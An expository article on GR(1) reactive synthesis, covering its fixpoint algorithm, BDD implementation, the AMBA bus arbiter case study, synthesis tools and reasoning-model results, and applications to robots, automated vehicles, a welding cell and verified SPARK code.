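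The algorithm also finds every winning state. Piterman's proof sketch uses König's lemma, by which an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node has an infinite path. Suppose the controller has a winning strategy from a state. If there were no limit on how often the assumptions could come true before the play reached qj, the lemma would give an infinite play in which they kept coming true without the play ever reaching qj. The controller would lose that play, so a limit must exist, and the state enters Y after finitely many passes.

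These are the dispatcher's moves when its goal is queue 1:

| Current state | Move | Choice if the server is up next | Choice if it is down next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (up,1) | switch goal | either queue | either queue |
| (up,2) | get closer | queue 1 | either queue |
| (down,1) or (down,2) | wait | queue 1 | either queue |

The moves for queue 2 are the mirror image.

This controller alternates less strictly than the dispatcher an engineer would write by hand. After serving queue 1, it may serve it once more before serving queue 2, so the order 1, 1, 2, 2 is possible. It also has eight states, one for each combination of u, c and the current goal.

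Bloem and colleagues reduce the number of states by merging a state that has just reached its goal with the same state under the next goal, when the controller can go from one to the other. This removes two of the dispatcher's states. In the remaining six, the goal changes as soon as a queue gets its turn, and the controller has to alternate. They found that merging can greatly reduce the number of states but makes the controller's symbolic representation larger, so it may not make the circuit smaller.

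Their paper contains some slips that affect anyone implementing the method from it. Two superscripts in the formulas are wrong, so the rule for switching goals tests an assumption instead of the guarantee qj, and the rule for waiting tests a guarantee instead of the assumption pi. The Java code tests the right conditions, but its loop for waiting starts at r = 2, while the formula covers every r.

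The dispatcher needs r = 1. Its two "down" states first appear in the first X, which doesn't contain (up,2). If the code skips the first X, it uses the second, which contains every state, so the controller may pick queue 2 when the server comes back. Going down again at the next step then counts as getting closer, because the "down" states are in the first Y. A server that alternates between up and down could therefore serve queue 2 every time it was up and starve queue 1, even though GF u holds. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, restate the rule with the right condition and for every r.

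A circuit must settle any choices the strategy leaves open. Bloem and colleagues take the outputs one at a time and work out when each may be 1 and when it may be 0. Where both are allowed, they choose whichever value makes the logic simpler. They substitute the result into the strategy before taking the next output, because the permitted values of one output can depend on another. Their circuits store the last inputs, the last outputs and the counter. For the dispatcher, this takes three bits, while the handwritten controller uses one.

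### What "polynomial" means

The algorithm's complexity is usually measured in *symbolic steps*, where one step is one computation of cox. With N states, each of the three nested loops can run about N times, and the algorithm has to process every pair of an assumption and a guarantee. A direct implementation therefore takes O(mnN³) steps.

A method that Browne and colleagues published in 1997 reduces this to O(mnN²) by reusing earlier results. Z only shrinks, so for fixed j, r and i, each new X is contained in the X from the previous pass of Z. The algorithm can start from that old X, and over the whole run this X can lose at most N states. There are at most about N values of r, so removing states takes on the order of N² steps for each assumption-guarantee pair. Checking that each X has stopped changing adds a similar number.

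Firman, Maoz and Ringert (2019) point out in *Performance heuristics for GR(1) synthesis and related algorithms* that storing the old sets takes extra memory. They also describe ways to stop early. For instance, because Z only shrinks, the algorithm can stop and report that the specification is unrealizable once some permitted first input has no answer in Z. For the dispatcher without GF u, this happens after the first guarantee, when Z is {(up,1)} and the controller has no answer if the server starts out down.

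Bloem and colleagues call the algorithm polynomial, meaning polynomial in the number of game states, $N$. With $k$ Boolean variables, $N = 2^k$, so the bound is $O(mn \cdot 4^k)$, exponential in the number of variables. GR(1) synthesis therefore still has one of the two exponentials in the complexity of general LTL synthesis.

The bound also limits only the number of steps. The time each step takes depends on how the program represents sets of states.

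### Binary decision diagrams

Listing a billion states would be impractical, so GR(1) tools represent each set of states as a Boolean function that is true for members of the set and false otherwise. They usually store the function as a *binary decision diagram* (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables that ends in "true" or "false". Every path tests the variables in the same order. The tool merges identical parts of the graph and removes tests that don't affect the result.

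The dispatcher's first Y, {(up,1), (down,1), (down,2)}, is represented by the function ¬u ∨ c=1. Its BDD tests u first and returns true if the server is down; otherwise it tests whether c is 1. With 30 variables, the set of all states where the server is up has about half a billion members, but its BDD has a single test.

For a fixed order of variables, each function has exactly one reduced BDD. The program can therefore check whether a set has stopped changing by comparing its old and new diagrams.

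It can also compute cox without looking at individual states:

1. Write S in terms of the next inputs and outputs, and combine it with the controller's transition rule using "and".
2. Eliminate each next output by setting it to false, then to true, and joining the two results with "or". This corresponds to "some output".
3. Join the result with the negation of the environment's transition rule using "or", so that forbidden inputs do no harm.
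4. Eliminate each next input in the same way as the outputs, but with "and" instead of "or". This corresponds to "every input".

For the dispatcher's first Y, step 1 gives ¬u′ ∨ c′=1. Setting c′ to 1 makes this true for any u′, so step 2 gives "true". The remaining steps leave it unchanged, so cox is the set of all states. For {(up,1)}, step 1 gives u′ ∧ c′=1, and step 2 reduces this to u′. Step 4 combines the cases u′ = false and u′ = true with "and", which gives "false", so cox is the empty set.

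Eliminating variables can take time exponential in their number, and the intermediate diagrams can become much larger than the result. Firman and colleagues describe two precautions. The first combines the "and" in step 1 with the elimination in step 2, so the program never builds the large intermediate diagram. The second keeps a transition rule as several smaller diagrams and eliminates each variable as soon as none of the diagrams left to combine contains it.

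The order of the variables can matter even more. Suppose a transition rule keeps 20 Boolean variables unchanged from one step to the next. If the BDD tests each variable's next value directly after its current value, it needs three tests per variable, or 60 in total. If it tests all 20 current values first, it has to distinguish every combination of them, which takes more than a million tests.

The program must therefore look for a good order. A common method, called sifting, moves each variable up and down the order and leaves it where the diagrams are smallest. Firman and colleagues keep the current and next copies of a variable together as they move, which helps when the two depend directly on each other but can slow the search when they don't. Yatskan, Shevrin and Maoz (2025), in *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking and Related Analyses*, look for good initial orders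 for both the variables and the recurrence conditions. They also discard intermediate sets that an analysis doesn't need. For example, checking whether a specification is realizable doesn't require keeping the sets that define the controller's moves.

The algorithm operates on whole sets of states, so it can use representations other than BDDs. Maderbacher and Bloem describe the sets with arithmetic formulas, which allow variables to be integers or real numbers. In one of their examples, a robot has to visit both ends of a track infinitely often. At each step it can stay or move one place left or right, and the wind can push it one place in either direction. The specification assumes that the wind blows each way infinitely often.

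The controller has the same structure as the dispatcher's. A counter records which end the robot is heading for and changes when the robot arrives. A headwind cancels the robot's movement, so the robot stays in place until the wind changes.

With such variables the calculation may never finish, because no algorithm can decide realizability for all specifications of this kind. A track of fixed length avoids this problem because it has finitely many positions. To get one program for tracks of every length, Maderbacher and Bloem synthesize controllers for a few short tracks, generalize them into a candidate program, and try to prove that it works for all lengths. If the proof fails, they obtain a track on which the program fails, synthesize a controller for that track, and generalize again.

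## How well has synthesis worked for hardware?

Bloem and colleagues tested the GR(1) algorithm on two small industrial designs, a bus arbiter from the chip designer ARM and a buffer from IBM. Earlier studies of synthesis had used toy examples such as lifts and traffic lights. The arbiter shows what the method can do and where it requires too much computation.

### The AMBA bus arbiter

The arbiter controls the Advanced High-Performance Bus (AHB), which is part of ARM's AMBA standard for connecting components on a chip. Up to 16 *masters*, such as processor cores, start transfers, and up to 16 *slaves* respond to them. Several masters can request the bus at once, and the arbiter selects which one gets it next.

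A master can make a single transfer or a burst of several, and it can lock the bus so that no other master can interrupt. In one example, masters 1 and 2 both request the bus at step 1, and master 1 also requests a lock. The arbiter grants master 1 the bus at step 2, and master 1 starts a burst of four transfers at step 3. The last transfer starts at step 6, and the arbiter moves the grant to master 2. But the slave isn't ready, so the last transfer takes longer and master 2 waits until step 8.

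The specification has four assumptions (A) and eleven guarantees (G). An "access" is a single transfer or a burst.

| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A1 | During a locked burst of unspecified length, the master that owns the bus eventually lowers its request. |
| A2 | The slave is ready infinitely often. |
| A3 | A master asks for a lock only while it requests the bus. |
| A4 | All inputs are off at the first step. |
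| G1 | A new access starts only after a step at which the slave is ready. |
| G2 | Once a locked burst of unspecified length starts, no other access starts until its master lowers its request. |
| G3 | Once a locked burst of four transfers starts, no other access starts until all four are finished. |
| G4 | When the slave is ready, the bus goes to the master that has the grant. |
| G5 | When the slave is ready, the bus becomes locked or unlocked according to the arbiter's stored decision. |
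| G6 | If no access starts at the next step, the bus keeps its owner and its lock. |
| G7 | When the arbiter decides on a new grant, it stores whether that master asked for a lock. |
| G8 | Between decisions, the grants and the stored lock decision stay the same. |
| G9 | The bus is fair to every master. |
| G10 | Only master 0 can get the bus without a request, and it gets the bus when there are no requests. |
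| G11 | Master 0 starts the first access. |

For the fairness guarantee, let ri mean that master i is requesting the bus, and let m be the number of the master that owns it. The specification requires, for every i,

GF(¬ri ∨ m=i).

The arbiter must ensure that, infinitely often, master i either has no request or owns the bus. A master that keeps requesting must therefore get the bus eventually. But if a master keeps dropping its request and raising it again, the arbiter may ignore it forever, because the condition holds each time the request drops. The lift's specification avoided this by requiring a call button to stay on until the lift arrived, but the arbiter's assumptions don't require masters to keep their requests on.

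ARM's standard doesn't require fairness, and an arbiter with fixed priorities would also comply. Bloem and colleagues added the fairness guarantee because without it the arbiter would not have to serve any master.

Fairness would be impossible if one master could lock the bus forever, as a client could in Pnueli's arbiter. Let ℓ mean that the bus's owner is performing a locked burst of unspecified length, and let b mean that the owner is requesting the bus. The first assumption is then

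G(ℓ → X F ¬b).

Whenever ℓ is true, the owner must lower its request at some later step. Until it does, the arbiter can't start another access.

This formula isn't in GR(1) form, so Bloem and colleagues replaced it with a tracker, s, that has three states:

- s = 0: the assumption requires nothing further of the owner for now.
- s = 1: the owner still has to lower its request.
- s = 2: the owner has just lowered its request, but ℓ was true at the same step, so it must do so again later.

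The assumption becomes GF(s=0 ∨ s=2).

The signal b is also an addition to the standard. Bloem and colleagues could have written a separate formula for each master, but they found that using b let them synthesize considerably larger arbiters. With separate formulas, every master would need its own tracker, and ten trackers with three states each have 59,049 possible combinations of states.

### Synthesis time and circuit size

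Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about 1.5 hours for 10 and about 21 hours for 12. Each extra master adds at least three Boolean variables, for its request, lock request and grant. Going from 10 to 12 masters therefore multiplied the number of possible states by at least 64, while the synthesis time grew about 14 times. If the time kept growing at that rate, an arbiter for 16 masters, the most the standard allows, would take more than five months. The estimate is rough because the growth was irregular. Ten masters took less time than nine, and Bloem and colleagues couldn't explain why.

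Their program spent most of its time constructing the strategy, particularly reordering the variables in its binary decision diagrams, and only a small fraction finding the winning region. An engineer can therefore find out whether a specification is realizable much sooner than the program can produce a circuit.

For one master, the synthesized arbiter was about as large as a handwritten one. For ten, it was about a hundred times larger, even after circuit optimization. The handwritten arbiter hardly grew with the number of masters.

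The difference arises partly because an engineer can write a single rule for choosing the next master and use it for any number of masters. The synthesis program instead derives the logic for each output from a strategy that covers every combination of signals. The strategy usually permits many different circuits, and the program has to find a small one. Bloem and colleagues expected better methods for this step to produce smaller circuits.

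The synthesized arbiter serves the masters in a fixed rotation because the specification has one fairness guarantee for each master and the algorithm handles the guarantees in order. The arbiter worked without problems when connected to handwritten components.

### Lessons from the specification

ARM's standard leaves many details open, so Bloem and colleagues had long discussions about how another engineer might read it and what the arbiter should therefore allow. An engineer who writes the arbiter by hand faces the same questions. The specification also needed signals that aren't in the standard, such as one that marks when the arbiter makes a decision, and the team's handwritten arbiter had similar ones.

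They found the finished specification short, readable and much easier to modify than a handwritten circuit description. The synthesized circuit was too complicated to modify by hand. They also doubted that they could have made the specification complete and consistent without a synthesis tool to test it.

Synthesis removes the need to verify the circuit against the specification, but engineers still have to check that the specification describes what they want. Bloem and colleagues reported that mistakes in the specification showed up immediately, because it was unrealizable or the circuit behaved nonsensically, but that the cause was hard to find.

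Staff at ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in the specification when they read a preliminary version of the paper. The published version also seems to contain one. According to its description, G10 forbids the arbiter to give the bus to any master except master 0 unless that master has requested it, but the printed formula forbids this only until the master's first request. The formula has an unmatched bracket, so this may be a misprint. A realizability check can't detect such a mistake, because weakening a guarantee makes the controller's task easier.

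IBM's buffer was a tutorial design that already had a good specification. Bloem and colleagues found that both designs fit GR(1) and had compact specifications. They also report that Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger later rewrote the AHB specification so that it took less work to synthesize. Like the signal b, the rewrite shows that the work of synthesis depends on how engineers write a specification as well as on what the circuit has to do.

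### Tools for full LTL

According to *Natural Synthesis*, industry has made limited use of reactive synthesis, mainly because of its reputation for high complexity and a lack of tools that scale to industrial systems. The paper cites only the original 2007 AMBA study for this, so the claim is weak evidence about current practice.

The tools have improved since then, including those that accept any LTL formula. Meyer, Sickert and Luttenberger developed Strix, which splits a formula into simpler ones and translates them into deterministic automata. Strix builds parts of the automata only when the game solver needs them, so if it finds a winning strategy in the parts it has built, it can skip the rest, which might have been enormous.

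The annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, compares synthesis tools by how many problems they solve and how large their solutions are. According to its project page, Strix won every LTL track from 2018 onwards, but other tools have since overtaken it. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses machine learning and ended Strix's run in the realizability tracks.

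In the LTL synthesis track of the 2025 competition, ltlsynt, part of the Spot (2025) collection of automata tools, solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems and SemML solved 1,295. Each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per problem. The synthesis workshop SYNT (2026) scheduled a presentation of the 2026 results, so the ranking may have changed again.

Designs with many clients are still difficult. *Natural Synthesis* collected 57 designs from the competition that, like the AMBA arbiter, come in different sizes, and used the largest version of each. The tools ltlsynt and SemML each solved 19 of the 57. The designs include various kinds of circuit, so these results are only indirect evidence about arbiters.

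### Circuits from reasoning models

In *Natural Synthesis*, large reasoning models wrote circuits in Verilog, a standard hardware description language. If a specification was unrealizable, the model had to write a circuit that acts as the environment and forces every controller to violate it. Each model had up to two chances to correct a circuit after the model checker returned a counterexample.

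| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved after up to two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |

With two corrections, GPT-5.5 solved 170 more of the competition's problems than ltlsynt. The result depended heavily on how much the model reasoned. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 on the first attempt. In the earlier experiments in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, GPT-5 solved 229, but it was allowed less reasoning, received no counterexamples and was given only realizable specifications.

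The comparison with conventional tools is imperfect. The models ran on their providers' computers, so the two methods didn't have the same resources. The competition's problems are also public, and the models may have seen some during training, although the researchers removed names and comments that might have given hints. But the model checker ran out of time on many of the proposed circuits, so the models may have solved more problems than were counted.

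Verilog probably helped the models because it can describe large circuits concisely. One of the 57 designs is a completion detector, which signals when every client has finished at least once since its last signal. The largest version has 27 clients, so it needs a 27-bit register with about 134 million possible values, but the program is only a few lines long. It sets a client's bit when that client finishes, signals when all the bits are set, and then clears the register. GPT-5.5 solved the largest versions of 41 of the 57 designs on average, and Gemini solved 38.

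An engineer can make the detector work for any number of clients by replacing 27 with a parameter, n. *Natural Synthesis* asked the models to generalize all 57 designs in this way. Gemini succeeded on about 38 and GPT-5.5 on about 36. However, the model checker could test only particular values of n, up to the largest in the competition, so a design that passed might still fail for a larger n.

### Proofs for every size, and numbers instead of bits

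Maderbacher and Bloem's method, which generalizes from a few example controllers, proves its programs correct for every size. The proof uses a condition that stays true throughout the run and a number called a *ranking function*. While the controller pursues a goal, this number can't increase or go below zero, and it falls whenever a particular assumption comes true. If a robot is heading for the left end of a track, for example, the ranking function can be its distance from that end.

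Maderbacher and Bloem tested their tool, Prasanva, on 31 problems in which robots moved around or a controller shared out resources. With a limit of five minutes per problem, it solved 29 and never used more than five example controllers. Sweap, a tool that Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas*, solved two. Issy constructed no controllers, though it showed that one specification was realizable. The comparison favours Prasanva because Maderbacher and Bloem wrote many of the problems and the other two tools had to treat the parameters as ordinary variables.

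Prasanva failed on a problem that combined wind with a gate, because the robot sometimes had to move away from its target and the tool couldn't find a ranking function. It also ran out of time on a four-dimensional grid before constructing its first example controller.

The example controllers come from a GR(1) solver that Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem developed in *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*. It handles systems with integer and real variables, which can take infinitely many values. The solver works with arithmetic formulas instead of binary decision diagrams, using an *SMT solver*, a program that can decide whether such a formula has a solution.

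Take the robot on the windy track again, with a position x that can be any real number between 0 and 6 and a wind d of any strength from −1 to 1. To find the positions from which it can be sure of reaching x < 1 in one step by moving left, the solver needs

x − 1 + d < 1 for every d from −1 to 1.

Eliminating d leaves x < 1, because d might be 1. The robot therefore can't reach the left end against the strongest wind.

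Eliminating variables in this way takes most of the solver's time. It can also produce very long formulas, so Maderbacher and colleagues simplify them after each elimination. Depending on the specification, their improvements made synthesis up to a hundred times faster and the synthesized programs up to a hundred times smaller.

For the robot, the solver produces a program with a few if-statements. When the robot is heading left, it checks whether the wind alone will take it below 1. If so, it does not move itself, which keeps it from overshooting the end of the track. Otherwise it moves left. Maderbacher and colleagues report that human experts can easily understand such programs, unlike the circuits that Bloem and colleagues obtained for the AMBA arbiter.

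## How is a synthesized controller connected to a robot or vehicle?

A GR(1) controller works in steps and chooses among finitely many moves, while a robot moves continuously. Engineers usually connect the two with three layers:

- a *finite abstraction*, which divides the robot's workspace into regions (or the states of a more complicated machine into cells) and lists the possible moves between them;
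- the GR(1) controller, which reads the sensors and chooses the next move;
- continuous controllers, which steer the motors so that the robot carries out the move.

The synthesis algorithm proves only the middle layer correct. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues point out in their survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) that such a guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. The guarantee carries over to the robot only if the abstraction and the continuous controllers match the robot's real behaviour.

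### Looking for Waldo

*Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) used GR(1) synthesis for robots that react to their sensors. In the first example, a robot has to look for Waldo in two of four regions. If it finds him, it must stay where it is, and otherwise it must keep looking.

The regions form a ring, so the robot can go from region 1 to region 2 or 4, from region 2 to region 1 or 3, and so on. The output ri is true when the robot is in region i. The only input, w, is true when the sensor has detected Waldo. The specification has these parts:

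| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed at the start | ¬w | The robot has not seen Waldo. |
| Assumed at every step | (¬r2 ∧ ¬r4) → (X w ↔ w) | The sensor reading can change only while the robot is in region 2 or 4. |
| Assumed at every step | w → X w | Once the robot has found Waldo, he stays there. |
| Guaranteed at the start | r1 | The robot is in region 1. |
| Guaranteed at every step | r1 → X(r1 ∨ r2 ∨ r4), and similar rules for the other regions | The robot stays in its region or moves to a neighbouring one. |
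| Guaranteed at every step | (r2 ∧ X w) → X r2, and the same for r4 | If the robot finds Waldo, it stays. |
| Guaranteed infinitely often | r2 ∨ w | The robot visits region 2 or has found Waldo. |
| Guaranteed infinitely often | r4 ∨ w | The robot visits region 4 or has found Waldo. |

Another rule makes exactly one of the four outputs true at each step.

The "∨ w" in the last two rows lets the search end. If the robot finds Waldo in region 2, w stays true, so both conditions hold while the robot stands still. If the conditions were GF r2 and GF r4 instead, the robot would have to stay in region 2 and also visit region 4, so the specification would be unrealizable.

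The synthesized controller sends the robot to region 2, then through region 1 or 3 to region 4, and back until it finds Waldo. The specification doesn't assume that he is there, so the search may go on forever. The specification also has no recurrence assumptions, so the robot can't satisfy it by waiting.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also simulated larger missions. In one, a robot checked on babies in a nursery and fetched an adult when a baby cried. Its controller had 41 states and took 2 seconds to compute. In a rescue mission, two aircraft searched for injured people and reported their locations to a ground ambulance. Each vehicle had its own controller and treated the others as part of its environment. The ambulance's controller had 282 states and took a minute to compute.

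### From a chosen region to a moving robot

The robots in these simulations were points whose velocity the program could set directly, and the regions were convex polygons. To move a robot from region 1 to region 2, a continuous controller calculates a smooth function over region 1 by solving Laplace's equation. The robot follows the slope of this function until it crosses the side that the two regions share. This works from any starting point in region 1, so the GR(1) controller can track the robot's position by region alone. Control theorists call the relation between the continuous model of the robot's motion and the discrete model of its regions a *bisimulation*, because each model can match every move of the other.

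At first, the robots read their sensors only when they entered a region. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, replaced this with a loop that runs continuously:

1. Read the sensors.
2. Use the readings and the GR(1) controller's current state to choose its next state.
3. Run the continuous controller that leads to the region for that state.
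4. When the robot enters the region, update the state and switch any other actions, such as a camera, on or off.

The robot can now change direction in the middle of a region, but it may switch its camera only when it enters the next region, some time after the sensor reading changed.

The proof applies to the physical robot only if the robot can make every move in the abstraction from every point where it might start, despite disturbances. Suppose a robot can travel at 1 metre per second and the wind can push it back at up to half a metre per second. It can cross a region 2 metres wide in at most 4 seconds. If the wind can push it back at 1 metre per second, the robot may never get across, so an abstraction that includes the crossing as an available move is wrong.

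Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how an autonomous vehicle could fail in this way. Its planner produced a path with a sharp turn for merging into traffic, opposite a concrete barrier. Another component limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the steering system. The vehicle couldn't follow the path and headed for the barrier. A safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further, so the vehicle could get stuck in the turn.

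An analysis found that the engineers had chosen unsuitable parameters for the shape of the planned paths. It found no inherent flaw in the software design. This example doesn't involve synthesis, but a GR(1) controller whose abstraction included the turn would have the same problem, and a realizability check wouldn't reveal it.

The duration of each action also matters. *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control* (Raman, Piterman and colleagues, 2015) considers a robot that starts in room 1 with its camera off. When it senses a person, it must turn the camera on and leave it on. It must also visit room 2 infinitely often. If the robot senses a person at the start, the synthesized controller sends it to room 2 and turns on the camera in a single step. But driving takes longer than turning on a camera, so the robot spends some time in room 1 with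 the camera on, a state that the discrete plan skips.

This does no harm here, but suppose we add a rule that the camera must never be on in room 1. The specification is still realizable, because the controller can change the room and the camera in the same step, but the real robot would break the rule whenever it sensed a person in room 1. In *Temporal Logic Robot Mission Planning for Slow and Fast Actions*, Raman therefore requires the intermediate states to be safe as well, which correctly makes the specification unrealizable for this robot.

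Durations can also undermine a liveness guarantee. Suppose each of the dispatcher's jobs takes three steps, the server goes down at every third step, and an outage destroys the job in progress. The specification is satisfied because the server is up infinitely often and the dispatcher gives each queue infinitely many turns, but no job ever finishes. In the specification, a job is done if the server is up when the dispatcher sends it, which is correct only if every job fits into one step.

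Finally, the environment has to obey its transition rules and the sensors have to report it correctly. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assumed perfect sensors. In their 2009 example, a robot looks for a fish called Nemo, and the specification assumes the robot can detect him in only four of the twelve regions. If the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, which is not one of the four, the GR(1) controller has no next state. If someone picks the robot up and moves it to an unexpected region, the program stops with an error.

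### Splitting a long task into short games

An accurate abstraction may need many regions, which can make the number of game states unmanageable. Suppose a vehicle has to drive along a road of 100 cells, and obstacles may block any combination of them. The obstacles alone have 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. But the vehicle's next few moves depend mainly on nearby obstacles, and if it looks only five cells ahead, there are 32 arrangements.

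Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Ufuk Topcu and Richard Murray developed *receding-horizon synthesis* to take advantage of this. The method replaces one long game with a series of short ones. For each guarantee GF q, the engineer does the following:

1. Divide the states into sets W0, W1, …, Wp, ordered by their distance from q. W0 contains the states where q is true.
2. For each set Wj except W0, choose a target set that is closer to q.
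3. Find an *invariant*, Φ, a condition that holds at the start of the task and that the controller can keep true throughout.
4. Synthesize a controller for each short game.

The specification of a short game has the form

(start in Wj ∧ Φ ∧ assumptions) → (transition rules ∧ G Φ ∧ GF target).

Each short game uses the same assumptions about the environment as the long game. When the vehicle reaches its target set, it is closer to q and Φ is still true, so the next controller can take over. Since there are finitely many sets, the vehicle reaches q after finitely many short games and then starts on the next guarantee.

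Φ has to exclude states from which the next short game would be lost. For example, a vehicle might reach its target just behind an obstacle, with no room left to change lanes. This would win the first game, but the second controller could not steer the vehicle around the obstacle. Φ can prevent this by requiring the vehicle to keep enough distance to get around an obstacle.

The engineer may fail to find suitable sets or a suitable Φ even if the long game has a winning strategy. A short game also can't cover a dead end beyond its horizon, so the specification may have to assume that the road ahead is never completely blocked.

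### Automated vehicles and supervisory control

Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, studied *tactical planners*, which make a vehicle's discrete decisions for the next seconds or minutes, such as when to change lanes. A strategic planner above them chooses the route, and an operational planner below them controls the speed and sudden evasive manoeuvres. Krook notes that showing a tactical planner to be safe enough by testing alone would take 255 million accident-free miles of driving. A software update could require starting again.

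One project in the thesis concerned a vehicle on a transport mission that had to be able to come to a safe stop. Krook, Roozbeh Kianfar and Martin Fabian modelled the vehicle together with its trajectory planner and low-level controller, and synthesized the tactical planner. In an earlier project, Krook and other colleagues designed a safe-stop supervisor by hand and verified it with model checking.

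Krook concluded that engineers can formally express the desired properties of tactical planners and prove that a planner has them. The main obstacle was the difficulty of anticipating how several properties will interact, or of inspecting the result. Krook also found that a safety argument based on such a proof places formal requirements on the vehicle's other subsystems and its surroundings. For a GR(1) planner, these requirements include the assumptions in the specification.

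The methods also had to work at both high and low levels of abstraction, so Krook and colleagues developed a way to compute abstractions automatically for systems with disturbances.

Krook used both reactive synthesis and *supervisory control theory*, which began with Ramadge and Wonham's work in the 1980s. In supervisory control, a system produces events, and a supervisor can prevent some of them, such as sending a job, but not others, such as a server failure. The supervisor must keep the system out of forbidden states and ensure that it can always reach a *marked* state, which stands for a completed task, while preventing as few events as possible.

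The dispatcher shows how this differs from GR(1). Suppose the marked state is the one in which both queues have had a turn on a working server. This state always remains reachable, because the server might come back and the dispatcher might pick the other queue. A supervisor therefore has nothing to prevent, and would permit a dispatcher that picks queue 1 forever and starves queue 2. A GR(1) controller has to serve both queues, but it needs the assumption GF u to do so, while the supervisor needs only the possibility that the server will return.

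In a comparison in the thesis, Zahra Ramezani, Krook and colleagues applied a tool for each method to a game of picking up sticks and to an autonomous driving problem. Krook concluded overall that each method has benefits that depend on the application. A supervisor suits a design in which another program chooses among the permitted actions, while GR(1) suits one in which the controller itself must ensure progress.

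### A welding cell

A GR(1) strategy can also leave choices open. *Monte Carlo Tree Search and GR(1) Synthesis for Robot Tasks Planning* (Wete, Greenyer and colleagues, 2021) uses these choices to shorten the cycle of a Volkswagen welding cell. Two robots weld eight points on a vehicle body. Each can reach five of them, including two that both can reach. The robots must weld certain corners first, and they would collide if they worked at the two shared points in a particular arrangement. A robot that breaks down returns to its home position for repair.

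A trajectory planner first calculates the robots' movements, their durations and the possible collisions. Spectra then synthesizes a controller that determines which robot may weld which point next, without taking durations or probabilities into account. While the cell is running, a program chooses among the permitted assignments by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations to the end of the cycle and picks the assignment with the best results.

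Wete and colleagues compared this search with Spectra's default, a random choice among the permitted assignments. They simulated 1,000 cycles for each setting, and each breakdown lasted a minute. The average cycle times were:

| Chance of a breakdown per assignment | Random choice | Search for 0.5 s | Search for 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.06 s | 9.37 s | 9.27 s |
| 0.25% | 12.39 s | 10.55 s | 10.60 s |
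| 1.25% | 17.26 s | 15.55 s | 15.36 s |

The search shortened cycles by about 10 to 16 percent compared with random choice, which is easy to beat. The comparison didn't include a schedule written by an experienced engineer.

When breakdowns were rare, doubling the search time didn't help. The fastest order for one robot takes 8.81 seconds and has it weld a shared point early. If the robot then breaks down, no other robot can reach its remaining points, and the cycle takes 69.26 seconds. A slower order leaves the shared point until last, so that the other robot can take it over. The search simulated only about 50 cycles in half a second, and few of those would have contained a breakdown, so there was little evidence for choosing between the two orders.

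The printed specification also seems incomplete. Wete and colleagues intended the robots to finish every task, but the specification contains no recurrence conditions, so it lets each robot go home after welding the points that only it can reach, even if the shared points are never welded. The simulated cycles did end, so the choices made at run time must have made up for the missing conditions.

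Synthesis took 0.6 seconds for two robots and 15 seconds for three. With four, Spectra froze while translating the specification into binary decision diagrams.

### Checking the generated code

Software generated from a correct strategy can still be faulty. The published proof of a synthesis method may contain a mistake, and so may the synthesis tool or the program that translates its output into code. Humphrey, Hamil and Huguet (2020), in *End-to-End Verification of Initial & Transition Properties of GR(1) Designs in SPARK*, therefore checked finished programs against their original specifications. They used SPARK, a programming language based on Ada, with tools that prove properties of programs.

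A modified version of the synthesis tool Salty generates controllers as SPARK code. The main procedure, `Move`, takes the next inputs and returns the next outputs. SPARK has to prove that if the inputs obey the environment's initial condition and transition rule, the outputs obey the controller's. Salty also writes into the code that each controller state corresponds to one particular combination of inputs and outputs, because the proof needs this fact. Engineers can also run the tests of the environment's rules in the finished program to detect a broken assumption.

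Humphrey and colleagues tried this on 40 specifications from five synthesis tools. Seven needed too much memory, and two produced errors because they were unusually large. SPARK partially proved two others and fully proved the remaining 29, whose controllers had up to about 4,000 transitions.

The work also uncovered a mistake in a specification for a team of drones. Two surveillance drones had to escort a third and keep it away from an enemy drone. The engineers had written the assumption that the enemy never enters region 1 or 2 as G ¬p, where p means that the enemy is in one of these regions, but it should have been G X ¬p.

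The two formulas mean almost the same thing in LTL but have different effects in the game. A transition rule has to restrict the environment's *next* move. Without the X, the enemy could enter region 1 and would break the rule only at the following step, when it had no legal move left. The controller then wins, so the synthesis tool gave it no next state. An earlier Python version of the controller produced runtime errors when it reached such states. Humphrey and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in an example from another synthesis tool, and Salty now warns about it.

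The proofs cover only initial conditions and transition rules. The dispatcher's specification contains only recurrence conditions, so SPARK would check none of it, and a program that always picked queue 1 would pass.

### Flights with a quadcopter

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, September 2026) reports flights of a small quadcopter, the PiHawk, under synthesized controllers. The flights show that the controllers run on a real aircraft, but they were indoors, so they give little evidence about outdoor conditions.

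In this approach, the abstraction consists of the robot's *capabilities*, such as planning a path or following it, instead of regions. The GR(1) controller activates a capability, waits until it reports an outcome such as success or failure, and then chooses the next one. A step therefore lasts until the capability finishes, and the abstraction allows for failed moves. The software translates the strategy into a state machine for ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework.

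Conner and colleagues compared several ways of writing the specifications, using a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that moves objects, and the quadcopter. A specification can give each capability its own Boolean variable, which takes ten variables for ten capabilities, or it can number the capabilities in binary, which takes four. Numbering usually made synthesis faster, but having fewer variables didn't reliably produce smaller controllers or binary decision diagrams.

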